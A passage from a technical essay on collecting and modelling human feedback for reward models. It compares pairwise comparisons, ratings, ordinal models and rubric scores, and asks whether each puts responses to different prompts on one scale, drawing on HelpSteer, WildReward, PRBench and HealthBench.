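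A developer can also have annotators judge only some of the pairs. Linking k responses takes at least k − 1 comparisons, and the choice of pairs matters. Suppose each comparison measures the gap between its two responses with variance v, and the developer spreads n comparisons evenly over the chosen pairs of nine responses.

| Design | Different pairs | Largest variance of any gap |
|---|---|---|
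| Every pair | 36 | 8v/n |
| One reference response against the other eight | 8 | 16v/n |
| A chain, each response against the next | 8 | 64v/n |

The chain does badly because the errors of all eight links add up in the gap between its two ends. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove that, for d items and n comparisons, the total squared error grows as d²/n when annotators judge every pair or use one reference item, but at least as fast as d³/n for a chain. In their experiments with Mechanical Turk workers, judging every pair gave the most accurate estimates and the chain gave the least accurate.

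Another poor design in their analysis has two densely compared groups with a single link between them. A developer who added one cross-prompt comparison to a same-prompt dataset would create this design. Nine dosage answers and nine limericks give 72 same-prompt pairs and one link. If every pair gets an equal share of the budget, the estimated gap across the link has a variance of 73v/n, compared with 17v/n if annotators judged all 153 possible pairs. The developer would have to repeat the linking comparison many times, or add more links, to estimate the two groups' relative levels well.

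### At most one bit

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If we know that annotators pick the better limerick 73 percent of the time, one more choice carries at most 0.84 bits, and if we know that they pick the right dose 99.995 percent of the time, it carries less than a thousandth of a bit. A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, and a score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits.

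Ratings don't necessarily teach more than comparisons. A developer can always turn two ratings into a comparison, and processing data can't add information, but this would make ratings more informative only if people compared items by rating both and subtracting. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues described earlier, direct comparisons usually contained fewer errors than comparisons computed from scores. The 2015 version of that study reports a smaller advantage. Its error rate for scoring distances is 20 percent, compared with 46 percent in the 2014 version, and for advertising taglines it finds slightly more contradictions among comparisons (44 percent) than among scores (42 percent).

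Minni and colleagues isolated the effect of reducing ratings to one-bit comparisons. They trained one model on 9,988 average ratings of image captions and another on 9,988 comparisons computed from such ratings, so the comparisons had no separate source of human error. The ratings model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.908, and the comparison model's at 0.874. The rank correlations, which ignore the size of the gaps between ratings, were almost the same, at 0.887 and 0.880. So the lost detail mattered more for the spacing of the captions than for their order. Most of the comparisons were between captions of different images, which gave the model information about rating levels across images that same-prompt comparisons would not.

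### Equal budgets

Shah and colleagues also worked out how accurately each protocol can estimate the quality of d items from n judgements. In their model, a rating is an item's quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison gives only the sign of a noisy difference in quality between two items, where the noise has standard deviation σ, as in Thurstone's model. They measure accuracy by the minimax error, which is the lowest worst-case expected squared error that any estimation method can achieve.

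For ratings, the calculation is short. Each item gets n/d ratings, and their average has a squared error of

σ_c² d/n

For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the squared error per item lies between

b_ℓ σ² d/n and b_u σ² d/n

The factors b_ℓ and b_u depend on σ and on how far apart the qualities can be, but not on n or d. Doubling the budget therefore halves the squared error under both protocols, so the choice between them depends on the noise. Comparisons are certain to have the lower minimax error when

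b_u σ² < σ_c²

and ratings when b_ℓ σ² > σ_c².

The known values of these factors are too loose to be much use in practice. If σ is 1 and qualities range from −1 to 1, the formulas in the 2014 paper put b_u at about 10,000 and b_ℓ at about 0.00002. Comparisons are then certain to do better only if σ_c is above 100, and ratings only if it is below 0.004, so the formulas don't settle which is better for values in between.

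For two responses, we can calculate the errors directly. Take the two limericks, with a true gap of 1, and suppose that ratings have σ_c = 1. With 50 ratings of each limerick, the standard error of the gap is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. With 100 comparisons, the developer observes how often the better limerick wins and works back to the gap. If the better limerick wins with probability p, the standard error is

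σ √(p(1 − p)/100) / φ(1/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution.

| Noise in comparisons, σ | Better limerick wins | Error from 100 comparisons | Error from 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1.41 | 76% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

If people compared two limericks by rating both and subtracting, σ would equal √2, as in the middle row. The protocols would then be almost equally accurate, even though each comparison yields only one bit. With 400 judgements, all the errors in the table would be half as large.

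The table counts judgements, but a comparison requires reading two limericks and a rating only one. For the same amount of reading as 100 comparisons, the developer could buy 200 ratings, with an error of 0.14. Comparisons would match that only if σ were about 0.9 or less. The 100 ratings also show how good each limerick is, to within 0.14, which no number of comparisons between the two can do.

Comparisons measure large gaps much less precisely than ratings do. For the two dosage answers, 100 ratings would measure the gap of 10 to within 0.2 if the rating scale were long enough, but 100 comparisons would almost certainly all have the same winner. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows σ. If the developer doesn't, comparisons reveal only the ratio of the gap to σ.

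Shah and colleagues advise developers to estimate both noise levels first, by collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers. This is hard for limericks, which have no correct score. Their theory also assumes that all items lie on one scale and that comparisons connect them, so for same-prompt comparisons it applies only within each prompt.

### Many prompts with different offsets

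Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse many prompts at once. They assume that the expected rating of response y to prompt x is f(x,y) + b(x). The reward model can represent f, but it may not be able to represent the prompt-dependent offset b. They compare fitting the ratings themselves with fitting the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt, using the same ratings for both. They judge each method by how well the trained model chooses among the responses to each prompt, so adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the result.

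Suppose annotators are lenient on prompts that call for long answers, and the reward model's inputs capture the length of a response but not the type of prompt. A model fitted to the raw ratings will learn to reward length, and may then score the longer of two limericks higher. The error bound that Lee and colleagues derive for this method includes a term for such mistakes, which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Taking differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt removes b(x), which eliminates this term.

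But taking differences also discards the variation between prompts, which can be useful. If the responses to each prompt all have nearly the same length, their differences give only a noisy estimate of how length affects quality. For linear reward models, Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better. Fitting differences is safer when the offsets are large and the model can't represent them, but fitting raw ratings can be more accurate when the offsets cause little error and responses to the same prompt are much alike. A developer who has collected ratings can try both methods, but one who has collected only same-prompt comparisons can't recover the ratings.

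A fixed number of labels can also cover either more prompts or more responses per prompt. In the bounds for general reward models, part of the error under both methods shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. Two responses to each of 5,000 prompts may therefore make a reward model more accurate on new prompts than ten responses to each of 1,000.

### Time and money

Prices are easiest to compare when a language model does the judging. To compare GPT-3.5's ratings with its choices, Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison. They ran each comparison in both orders, so each query cost about 0.6 cents, the same as a rating. The comparisons cost four times as much in total because the five responses to each instruction took five queries to rate but twenty to compare, two for each of the ten pairs.

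Prices for model judgements soon fell. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) paid $100 for about 50,000 comparisons by a later version of GPT-3.5, again in both orders, or 0.2 cents per comparison. Human judgements of 2,000 comparisons, using two annotators, cost them $720, or 36 cents per comparison. That total covers both same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons, so it doesn't show which cost more. Cross-prompt comparisons can save money at an earlier stage, because the developer needs only one response to each prompt.

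Studies seldom report the cost of human judgements separately for each protocol. In the earlier study, Bansal and colleagues paid workers $18 an hour and spent $1,000 in total on 4,000 ratings and 2,000 choices. That averages 17 cents per judgement, or about 33 seconds of work if the whole sum went on wages.

In measured tasks, comparing items took less time than scoring them, but the advantage is smaller than the reported times suggest. In the 2015 study by Shah and colleagues, workers who compared items finished in 27 to 56 percent less time than workers who scored them, depending on the task. For search results, the median time was 105 seconds for comparing and 185 seconds for scoring. These times are for whole tasks, and the comparison version presented the items in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, the workers who compared gave half as many answers and spent about as long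 on each as the workers who scored.

Asking annotators for more detail than a plain choice seems to add little time. Whitfill and Slocum report that stating a dollar value for the better response took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing, though the annotators estimated this themselves and were not timed.

Experts' time costs far more, and detailed scoring takes up a lot of it. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a court order. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 had written answers at three intended levels of quality. A lawyer either scored three answers against a rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The median time was 4.73 minutes per rubric score and 1.92 minutes per comparison. At $125 an hour, the rate the researchers assumed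 for most of the lawyers, that is about $9.90 and $4.00. The whole project took 242 hours, which they valued at $48,500, although some lawyers worked without pay.

With three answers, both protocols need three judgements, so comparisons take less time in total as well as per judgement. With six answers, six rubric scores would take 28 minutes and the 15 possible comparisons 29, if the time per judgement stayed the same. The comparisons may also have been quicker because each answer appeared in two pairs, so the lawyers had already read much of the text by the second and third pairs. However, the times exclude writing the rubrics, so they understate how long rubric scoring takes.

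The lawyers' comparisons were not only quicker but also matched the intended order more often. They favoured the higher-quality answer 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for rubric scores, counting ties as half. But the better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues had returning lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which they had reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the preference for better answers above chance. Longer legal answers may be better, but the lawyers may also have been quicker at comparisons partly because they used length as a shortcut. The study therefore gives good evidence of how long each method takes, but weaker evidence of how much we learn about quality from each judgement.

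### The same tasks with ratings and preferences

Most comparisons of reward models trained on ratings with those trained on preferences also vary the prompts, responses or annotators. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by adding preferences to the HelpSteer2 ratings. Annotators first rated both responses to a prompt from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then either chose one of six preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" with no option for a tie, or rejected both responses.

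Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair, then dropped pairs where even those three differed widely or where the average rounded to zero. These rules removed about 30 percent of the pairs and left 7,118. Developers who filter this strictly pay for many judgements they never use.

The preferences correlated with the differences in helpfulness ratings at 0.90. Part of this agreement may arise because annotators had just rated both responses when they chose between them. The preferences still added detail, since 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had a consistent winner.

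The researchers trained their reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For the ratings they used squared error, and for the preferences they tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. Let Δ be the winner's reward minus the loser's, and let m be 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" or "much better":

- regular loss: −log σ(Δ)
- margin loss: −log σ(Δ − m)
- scaled loss: −m log σ(Δ)

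σ is again the logistic function. The margin loss encourages a larger gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the dataset. It therefore prioritises strong preferences when the reward model can't fit every pair, but it doesn't specify how large any gap should be.

The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks. Each task has one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the chosen response higher.

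| Training data | Loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five qualities | Squared error | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | Squared error | 93.0 |
| Preferences | Regular | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences | Regular | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences | Margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences | Scaled | 93.7 |

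The best model trained only on ratings and the best trained only on preferences differ by 0.3 points, too little to separate them on a test of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it. Their conclusion is supported by the gain from 91.5 to 92.7 when the scaled loss replaces the regular loss, which ignores the strength of each preference.

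Training on ratings and then on preferences gave the best result. The researchers raised its score to 94.1 with ExPO, a technique that moves the network's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them. This was the highest score on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. The gain from combining the two kinds of data is small, but an annotator who has already read and rated both responses needs little extra time to choose between them.

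RewardBench tests only the order of responses to the same prompt, so the near tie between ratings and preferences doesn't show whether either produces comparable levels or units. The researchers also used the combined model for reinforcement learning with a leave-one-out baseline, which cancels the levels. The trained policy scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a test of answers to difficult user requests, up from 55.7 before this training.

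For filtering training data by an absolute threshold, Wang and colleagues recommend a model trained on ratings instead. They base this on what the scores mean, not on a filtering experiment. The ratings model's predictions typically stay between 0 and 4, where each number has a written definition. The combined model's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. It was first trained on ratings, but the preference loss in the second stage did not constrain its scores to the original scale.

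## Do ratings place different prompts on one scale?

Ratings can put different prompts on one scale only if annotators hold every prompt to the same standard, which no choice of loss function can ensure. Two datasets from the same research group allow a partial check. The level of the human ratings clearly varies from prompt to prompt in one dataset but hardly varies in the other.

Ratings have an advantage over same-prompt comparisons, because training with squared error ties the reward model's average reward for each prompt to the average rating. This also means that if annotators gave a reply to "make it better" top marks because nobody could have done more with that request, a perfectly trained reward model will give it top marks too.

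### What a 4 can mean

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave annotators a written definition of every point on a scale from 0 to 4. A response scores 4 for helpfulness if it is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", 3 if it leaves "some room for improvement", and 1 if it is "usable and helpful in a small way".

These definitions mix two standards. The top of the scale is defined mainly in terms of the request, and the bottom in terms of how useful the response is. The two standards agree for most prompts but lead to different ratings for Prompt C. A reply that asks the user to paste in the missing text does all that anyone could do with the request, but it is almost no use to the user.

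An annotator who rates a response 4 out of 5 may mean that it is close to the best possible answer, is better than expected, or would be quite useful to the person who asked. The ratings below are invented, and each cell gives the better response's rating first.

| What the rating measures | A, the drug dosage | B, the limerick | C, the vague request | Order of the better responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
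| Closeness to the best possible answer | 5 and 1 | 4 and 3 | 5 and 4 | A and C tie, then B |
| Quality relative to expectations | 3 and 1 | 5 and 4 | 4 and 3 | B, C, A |
| Usefulness to the user | 5 and 1 | 4 and 3 | 2 and 1 | A, B, C |

The right dose gets only a 3 in the middle row because people expect a correct answer to a factual question, whereas a lively limerick may surprise them. All three readings rank the two responses to each prompt in the same order, so a benchmark that compares responses to one prompt at a time can't show which reading the annotators used.

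In our example, only ratings of usefulness put the responses in the order of their true values, but usefulness isn't always what a developer needs. A developer choosing examples to teach a model good habits might well want to keep the reply that asks for the missing text. Expectations are the least stable standard because they rise as people get used to better models, so a response rated 4 in the past may be worse than one rated 4 now.

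Annotators run into this problem in practice. While collecting HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had to clarify how to judge helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear, along with other edge cases. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more. Any shared convention would make ratings more consistent, so we can't infer from the higher agreement what a 4 meant.

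### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

The share of rating variance that lies between prompts gives some indirect evidence of whether annotators use a common scale across prompts. If they do, and models answer some prompts better than others, two responses to one prompt should get more similar ratings than two responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated this share for helpfulness ratings at 0.26 on HelpSteer's validation set and −0.01 on HelpSteer2's. (The estimate can fall below zero when ratings of responses to the same prompt differ more than ratings of responses to different prompts.) The much larger training sets gave 0.24 and 0.02, so small samples don't explain the difference.

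The two datasets differ in many ways besides the share.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to each prompt | Four, all from one 43-billion-parameter model | Two, always from different sources |
| Annotators per response | One | At least three |
| Rating protocol | Each response independently | Both responses, one after the other |
| Pool of annotators | About 200 | About 1,000 |
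| Prompts | Single requests, many with a long reference text | Mostly real ChatGPT users' requests, 29 percent with several turns |

The difference in protocol is a plausible cause, because rating two responses in sequence encourages annotators to compare them. An annotator might give the flat limerick a 3 if it were the only one, but lower it to a 2 after reading the livelier one. The ratings then describe the gap between the two limericks better, but are less informative about how good either one is.

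Even a weak tendency of this kind could remove the whole between-prompt share. Suppose the share would be 0.26 if annotators rated each response alone, but that annotators who see two responses together move both ratings towards the overall average, by a quarter of the distance between it and the pair's average. If the overall average is 2.8, two limericks that would have got 4 and 3 now get about 3.8 and 2.8. When every pair is shifted this way, the gap within each pair is unchanged, but the between-prompt share falls to about −0.02.

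However, a share near zero doesn't mean that the ratings are purely relative. If annotators had centred every pair on the same midpoint, one rating would determine the other and the estimated share would be −1. In HelpSteer2 the two ratings look almost unrelated, so pairs still differ in their averages. In training experiments, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that using those averages improved a reward model's choices across prompts.

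Another reason to suspect relative rating is that helpfulness in HelpSteer2 was almost unrelated to the length of the prompt (a correlation of −0.08) and to the number of turns (−0.05), even though Wang and colleagues deliberately sampled prompts across levels of complexity. On an absolute scale, we might expect harder prompts to have worse answers and therefore lower ratings.

The responses could also explain the contrast. Four samples from one model, as in HelpSteer, tend to succeed or fail together, while HelpSteer2 pairs responses from different sources, including human writers and models with 8 to 340 billion parameters. Mixing sources adds variance within prompts and so lowers the share between prompts. Helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer have a variance of 0.96, of which 24 percent, or 0.23, lies between prompts. In HelpSteer2 the total variance is 1.61. If the part between prompts had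 stayed at 0.23, its share would have fallen to 14 percent, which is still well above 2 percent.

So the wider mix of responses isn't enough unless the variance between prompts also fell, and that variance may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the protocol. For example, a weak model that can't summarise long documents will give four poor responses to every prompt that asks for a summary. If stronger models replace it, or the developer includes fewer such prompts, many of the low-rated prompts disappear.

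HelpSteer's share of 0.26 is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe the ratings as independent, but they told annotators to expect "a variable number of outputs", so one person may have rated several responses to the same prompt. If so, a lenient annotator would raise all of those ratings together, and the share would include leniency as well as quality. Noise lowers the share, because only one person rated each response and random errors add variance within prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculate that correcting for noise would raise the share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single annotator is.

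Factors other than quality can also produce a high share. For Reddit comments, the same researchers found that 49 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the votes lay between posts. The figure fell to 39 percent when they corrected for each post's exposure.

### Why one attribute kept its level

Annotators for both datasets also rated four other attributes, and one of them behaved very differently. The shares below come from the training sets.

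| Attribute | Share in HelpSteer | Share in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Correctness | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Coherence | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Complexity | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Wang and colleagues based the HelpSteer2 guidelines on those for HelpSteer, which define complexity independently of the prompt. A response gets a 0 if a child could understand its language and a 4 if it reads like the work of an expert. The HelpSteer guidelines explicitly define verbosity relative to the prompt, so two responses of the same length can get different scores depending on what the user asked for.

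Complexity kept almost its whole share in HelpSteer2, which shows that people can rate two responses together without losing the level. This may be possible because complexity has a clearer definition, based on a fixed external standard. But the high share may instead come from the responses themselves, because the topic of a prompt tends to determine the vocabulary of every response to it. Two answers about tax law will both be complex whoever wrote them, but they can easily differ in helpfulness.

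Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the response source, the annotators and the protocol. An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning the same responses to be rated alone or in pairs, with annotators from the same pool. If the share fell only for the paired ratings, the protocol would be the cause.

### Equal steps and unequal gains

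Even if annotators agree on what a 4 means, the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth as much as the step from 3 to 4. In the table of invented ratings, the usefulness reading puts the better responses to the three prompts in the right order. But the gain is 4 points on the dosage prompt and 1 on the limerick, although the true gains are 10 and 1. The largest possible gain on a five-point scale is 4 points, and a gain a tenth as large would round to zero. Training with squared error then fits the reward model to these compressed gaps as if they were exact.

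Ordinal regression uses only the order of the categories. In its standard form, every response has a hidden quality q(x,y), and K categories are separated by K − 1 cut-offs, θ₁ < θ₂ < … The model assumes that

P(h > k) = σ(q(x,y) − θₖ)

where h is the rating and σ is the logistic function. The developer fits the cut-offs together with the qualities, so they can be unevenly spaced. For each rated response, the loss is

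L = −Σₖ [1(h > k) log P(h > k) + (1 − 1(h > k)) log(1 − P(h > k))]

with the sum running from k = 1 to K − 1, and 1(h > k) equal to 1 if the rating is above k and 0 otherwise. The loss in effect turns one rating into several yes-or-no questions. Suppose there are four categories, an annotator gives a 3, and the model puts the probabilities of a rating above 1, above 2 and above 3 at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answers are yes, yes and no, so the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.7 − log 0.8, or about 0.69.

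Adding 6 to the hidden quality of the replies to Prompt C would change all these probabilities, so ordinal regression also penalises a wrong level. It still assumes that annotators apply the same cut-offs to every prompt, which is false if they grade replies against what they expect for each prompt. It also doesn't solve the problem of units, because it measures gaps relative to the noise in people's ratings, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

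Coarse quality ratings can also be combined with same-prompt preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. Training on preferences alone pushes every winner towards the top of the scale and every loser towards the bottom, so a dull limerick and an answer recommending a dangerous dose move towards the same rating if both lost their comparisons.

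The paper's remedy is to label some responses as good, normal or bad, and to train the model to score each one in the matching part of the scale. If both limericks are labelled good, the flat one's score only has to move to the lower end of the good range. For a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three reward model benchmarks rose slightly, from 68.5 to 68.9 percent. This suggests that the labels didn't harm the ranking of responses within each prompt, but it doesn't show whether scores are comparable across prompts.

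### Satisfaction in real conversations

Users also judge responses without being asked, when they thank a chatbot or complain about its answer. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such reactions from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Clear reactions are uncommon. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17 percent were negative, 1 percent positive and the rest neutral.

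A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each follow-up message and sorted the user's reaction into one of five categories. The researchers dropped the neutral cases that remained after further processing and kept about 186,000 labels in four levels:

1. The user rejects the response.
2. The user points out an error.
3. The user builds on the response with interest or approval.
4. The user expresses clear satisfaction.

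They trained WildReward with the ordinal loss above and defined its score as

R = 1 + P(h > 1) + P(h > 2) + P(h > 3)

The final score is the expected category, which is 2.8 with the probabilities from the earlier example. Unlike the loss, this score treats the categories as equally spaced. Moving a response from rejection to error correction adds 1 point, and so does moving it from interest to clear satisfaction.

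User satisfaction can also differ from what a developer means by quality. For example, users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels affected by this. Without the correction, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on test cases where refusal is the better response fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent. Errors in only 0.3 percent of the labels had this large an effect, presumably because the dataset contains few other examples of correct refusals.

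The WildReward paper tests whether its model's scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 responses from held-out WildChat conversations. Each response is labelled by whether the user was satisfied or dissatisfied. The metric is the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen response from the satisfied group scores higher than one from the dissatisfied group. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two responses usually answer different prompts, so offsets between prompts lower the ROC-AUC. WildReward had a significantly higher ROC-AUC than the conventional reward models tested, which had learned from same-prompt preferences.

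This is a more relevant test than a same-prompt benchmark, but it favours WildReward because the training and test labels came from the same collection of conversations and almost the same labelling procedure. When the user's message was unclear, the prompt for the five categories also allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the response itself and label it level 3 if it was good or level 1 if it was poor. Some training and test labels may therefore record that model's opinion. Two of the researchers checked the test set by hand and removed complaints that reflected only personal preference, which makes the test labels cleaner but not independent of the training labels.

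Users also choose their own prompts, so their leniency is confounded with the topic. Suppose half the conversations are about code, where 70 percent of users are dissatisfied, and half are about poems, where 30 percent are. A model that gives every coding answer a 0 and every poem a 1 gets a ROC-AUC of 0.70 without using the responses. If the coding answers really are worse, the model has learned a useful difference in quality, but if people who ask for poems are just more polite, it has learned only a difference between users. WildReward could have learned the same pattern from its training data, which would raise its score on the test. Testing a model that sees only the prompts would show how much of the result comes from such patterns.

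WildReward's advantage in predicting satisfaction on WildChat didn't carry over to annotators' ratings of helpfulness. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used WildReward to select responses across HelpSteer prompts, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for six other reward models. Satisfied users and trained annotators may mean different things by a good response, so neither source is the true scale.

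### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Many chatbots let users mark a response with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which is a rating scale with two categories, so the ordinal model has only one cut-off. Unlike a same-prompt comparison, a single thumb carries some information about the level, because adding 6 to a response's score changes the predicted chance of approval. But users may approve both the right dose and a decent limerick nearly every time, and the labels then give little information about which is worth more. Peng and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on data from satisfied and dissatisfied users can't rank responses. That seems too strong, since its predicted probabilities give a ranking, though perhaps a poor one among responses that almost everyone likes.

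Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses such unpaired labels to train a policy directly. It pushes the score that DPO gives a response, β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], above a reference point for approved responses and below that point for disapproved ones. The labels are absolute, but the resulting scores, like DPO's, are not comparable across prompts. With β = 1, a response that started with a probability of 50 percent cannot score above 0.69, however much users like it, while one that started at 1 percent can reach 4.6.

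## Do rubrics make scores comparable across prompts?

Writing a separate rubric for each prompt does not make scores comparable across prompts. Dividing by the points available gives every rubric the same maximum, but a response still scores higher on easy criteria than on hard ones. Rubrics do leave annotators less room to apply personal scales, and policies trained on rubric scores have done better than those trained on single overall ratings.

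A general rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt. For example, *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to apply any written principle, such as favouring clear and concise language, to any prompt. A prompt-specific rubric lists what a good response to one particular prompt should contain. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 finance and law professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each of 1,100 tasks.

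### How criteria become a score

PRBench uses the same scoring rule as HealthBench, the medical test described earlier. Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, which is negative for faults, and let Iᵢ be 1 if the response has the property described and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

s = (sum of all wᵢIᵢ) / (sum of the positive wᵢ)

Here is an invented rubric for Prompt A, with the points each response earns.

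| Criterion | Weight | Right dose | Dangerous dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the highest safe daily dose | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bases the dose on the child's weight | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends more than the safe daily dose | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Total | | 13 | −5 |
| Score (total divided by 18) | | 0.72 | −0.28 |

A response scores 1 if it meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults, and a serious fault can make its score negative. PRBench averages the scores over all prompts and replaces a negative average with zero.

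The score depends on how the writer words the criteria. If the writer replaced the penalty with 10 points for staying within the safe daily dose, the right answer would score 23/28, or 0.82, instead of 0.72. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also use an alternative that subtracts the lowest possible total, here −10, from the top and bottom of the fraction. The two responses then score 0.82 and 0.18 with either wording. But with this alternative, adding a penalty for a fault that no response has raises every score below 1.

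### Why a common maximum is not a common scale

According to Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, dividing the rubric score by the total weight "makes rewards comparable across prompts that differ in rubric count or weights". *RAR^2* (2026) makes the same claim. The division stops responses from earning more just because their rubric is longer, but it doesn't adjust for difficulty.

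Suppose the rubric for the limerick prompt has 10 points, and the livelier limerick earns 8 while the flat one earns 6. The rubric for "make it better" has 3 points, 2 for asking the user to paste in the text and 1 for suggesting a sample edit. The better reply asks for the text, and neither reply suggests an edit.

| Prompt | Points available | Rubric scores | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the drug dosage | 18 | 0.72 and −0.28 | 8 and −2 |
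| B, the limerick | 10 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 5 and 4 |
| C, the vague request | 3 | 0.67 and 0.00 | 1 and 0 |

The rubrics correctly rank the two responses to each prompt. But a reply with 2 points out of 3 scores higher than a flat limerick with 6 out of 10, because asking for missing text is easier than writing a good limerick. Keeping the three highest-scoring responses would replace the limerick with this reply and lower the set's average worth from 5.7 to 4.7.

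The writer can also change the scale by accident. If a rubric has W points and the writer adds a criterion worth v that every response meets, a score of s becomes

(Ws + v) / (W + v) = [W / (W + v)] s + v / (W + v)

Multiplying by W/(W + v) shrinks every gap between scores, and adding v/(W + v) raises each score. Adding 3 points for politeness to the rubric for C would change its scores from 0.67 and 0 to 0.83 and 0.50.

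Removing a criterion can reverse the choice between policies. With the rubrics in the table, the careful policy gains 1.00 on the dosage prompt and the polished policy gains 0.20 + 0.67 = 0.87 on the other two. If the rubric writer leaves out the sample edit, which neither reply offers, the better reply to C scores 1.00. The polished policy then gains 1.20 in total, so it wins despite giving the dangerous dose.

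The weights don't solve this problem, because writers set them relative to the prompt. PRBench reserves 8 to 10 points for criteria "without which the response would fail to adequately address the prompt", so rhyme in a limerick and safety in a dosage could both get 10 points. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats prompts with more criteria as typically harder, but a long list may only mean that the rubric's writer was thorough.

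*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) found that a code change's score depends on which rubric is used to judge it. The study generated three rubrics independently for each coding task and had the same 400 code changes judged five times under each. Repeated scores for a code change under the same rubric had a standard deviation of 0.02, while its average score had a standard deviation of 0.08 between rubrics. The rubrics were of similar length and gave similar weight to each aspect of quality, so the difference came from the particular criteria. All three sets of rubrics were about equally good at telling good submissions from bad ones within a task, although the exact rankings changed.

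### What HealthBench shows about reliability

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 with 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur in many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,474 of the conversations to test Google's AI answers, and counted 85 percent of the criteria for those conversations as specific to one conversation.

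OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is the language model that applies the criteria. To check its judgement, 186 physicians graded responses on the consensus criteria, usually two per case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed these 60,896 judgements and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Since 77 percent of all the judgements were "met", two physicians who guessed "met" at that rate would agree about 65 percent of the time, so agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is only about 0.36.

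GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Macro F1 measures this agreement by averaging accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, counting both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 0.707 from a separate run. Between physicians, macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variance in the verdicts, which suggests that answers to narrow yes-or-no questions depend little on each physician's personal scale. However, the physicians didn't give overall ratings, so we can't tell how much the rubric reduced those differences.

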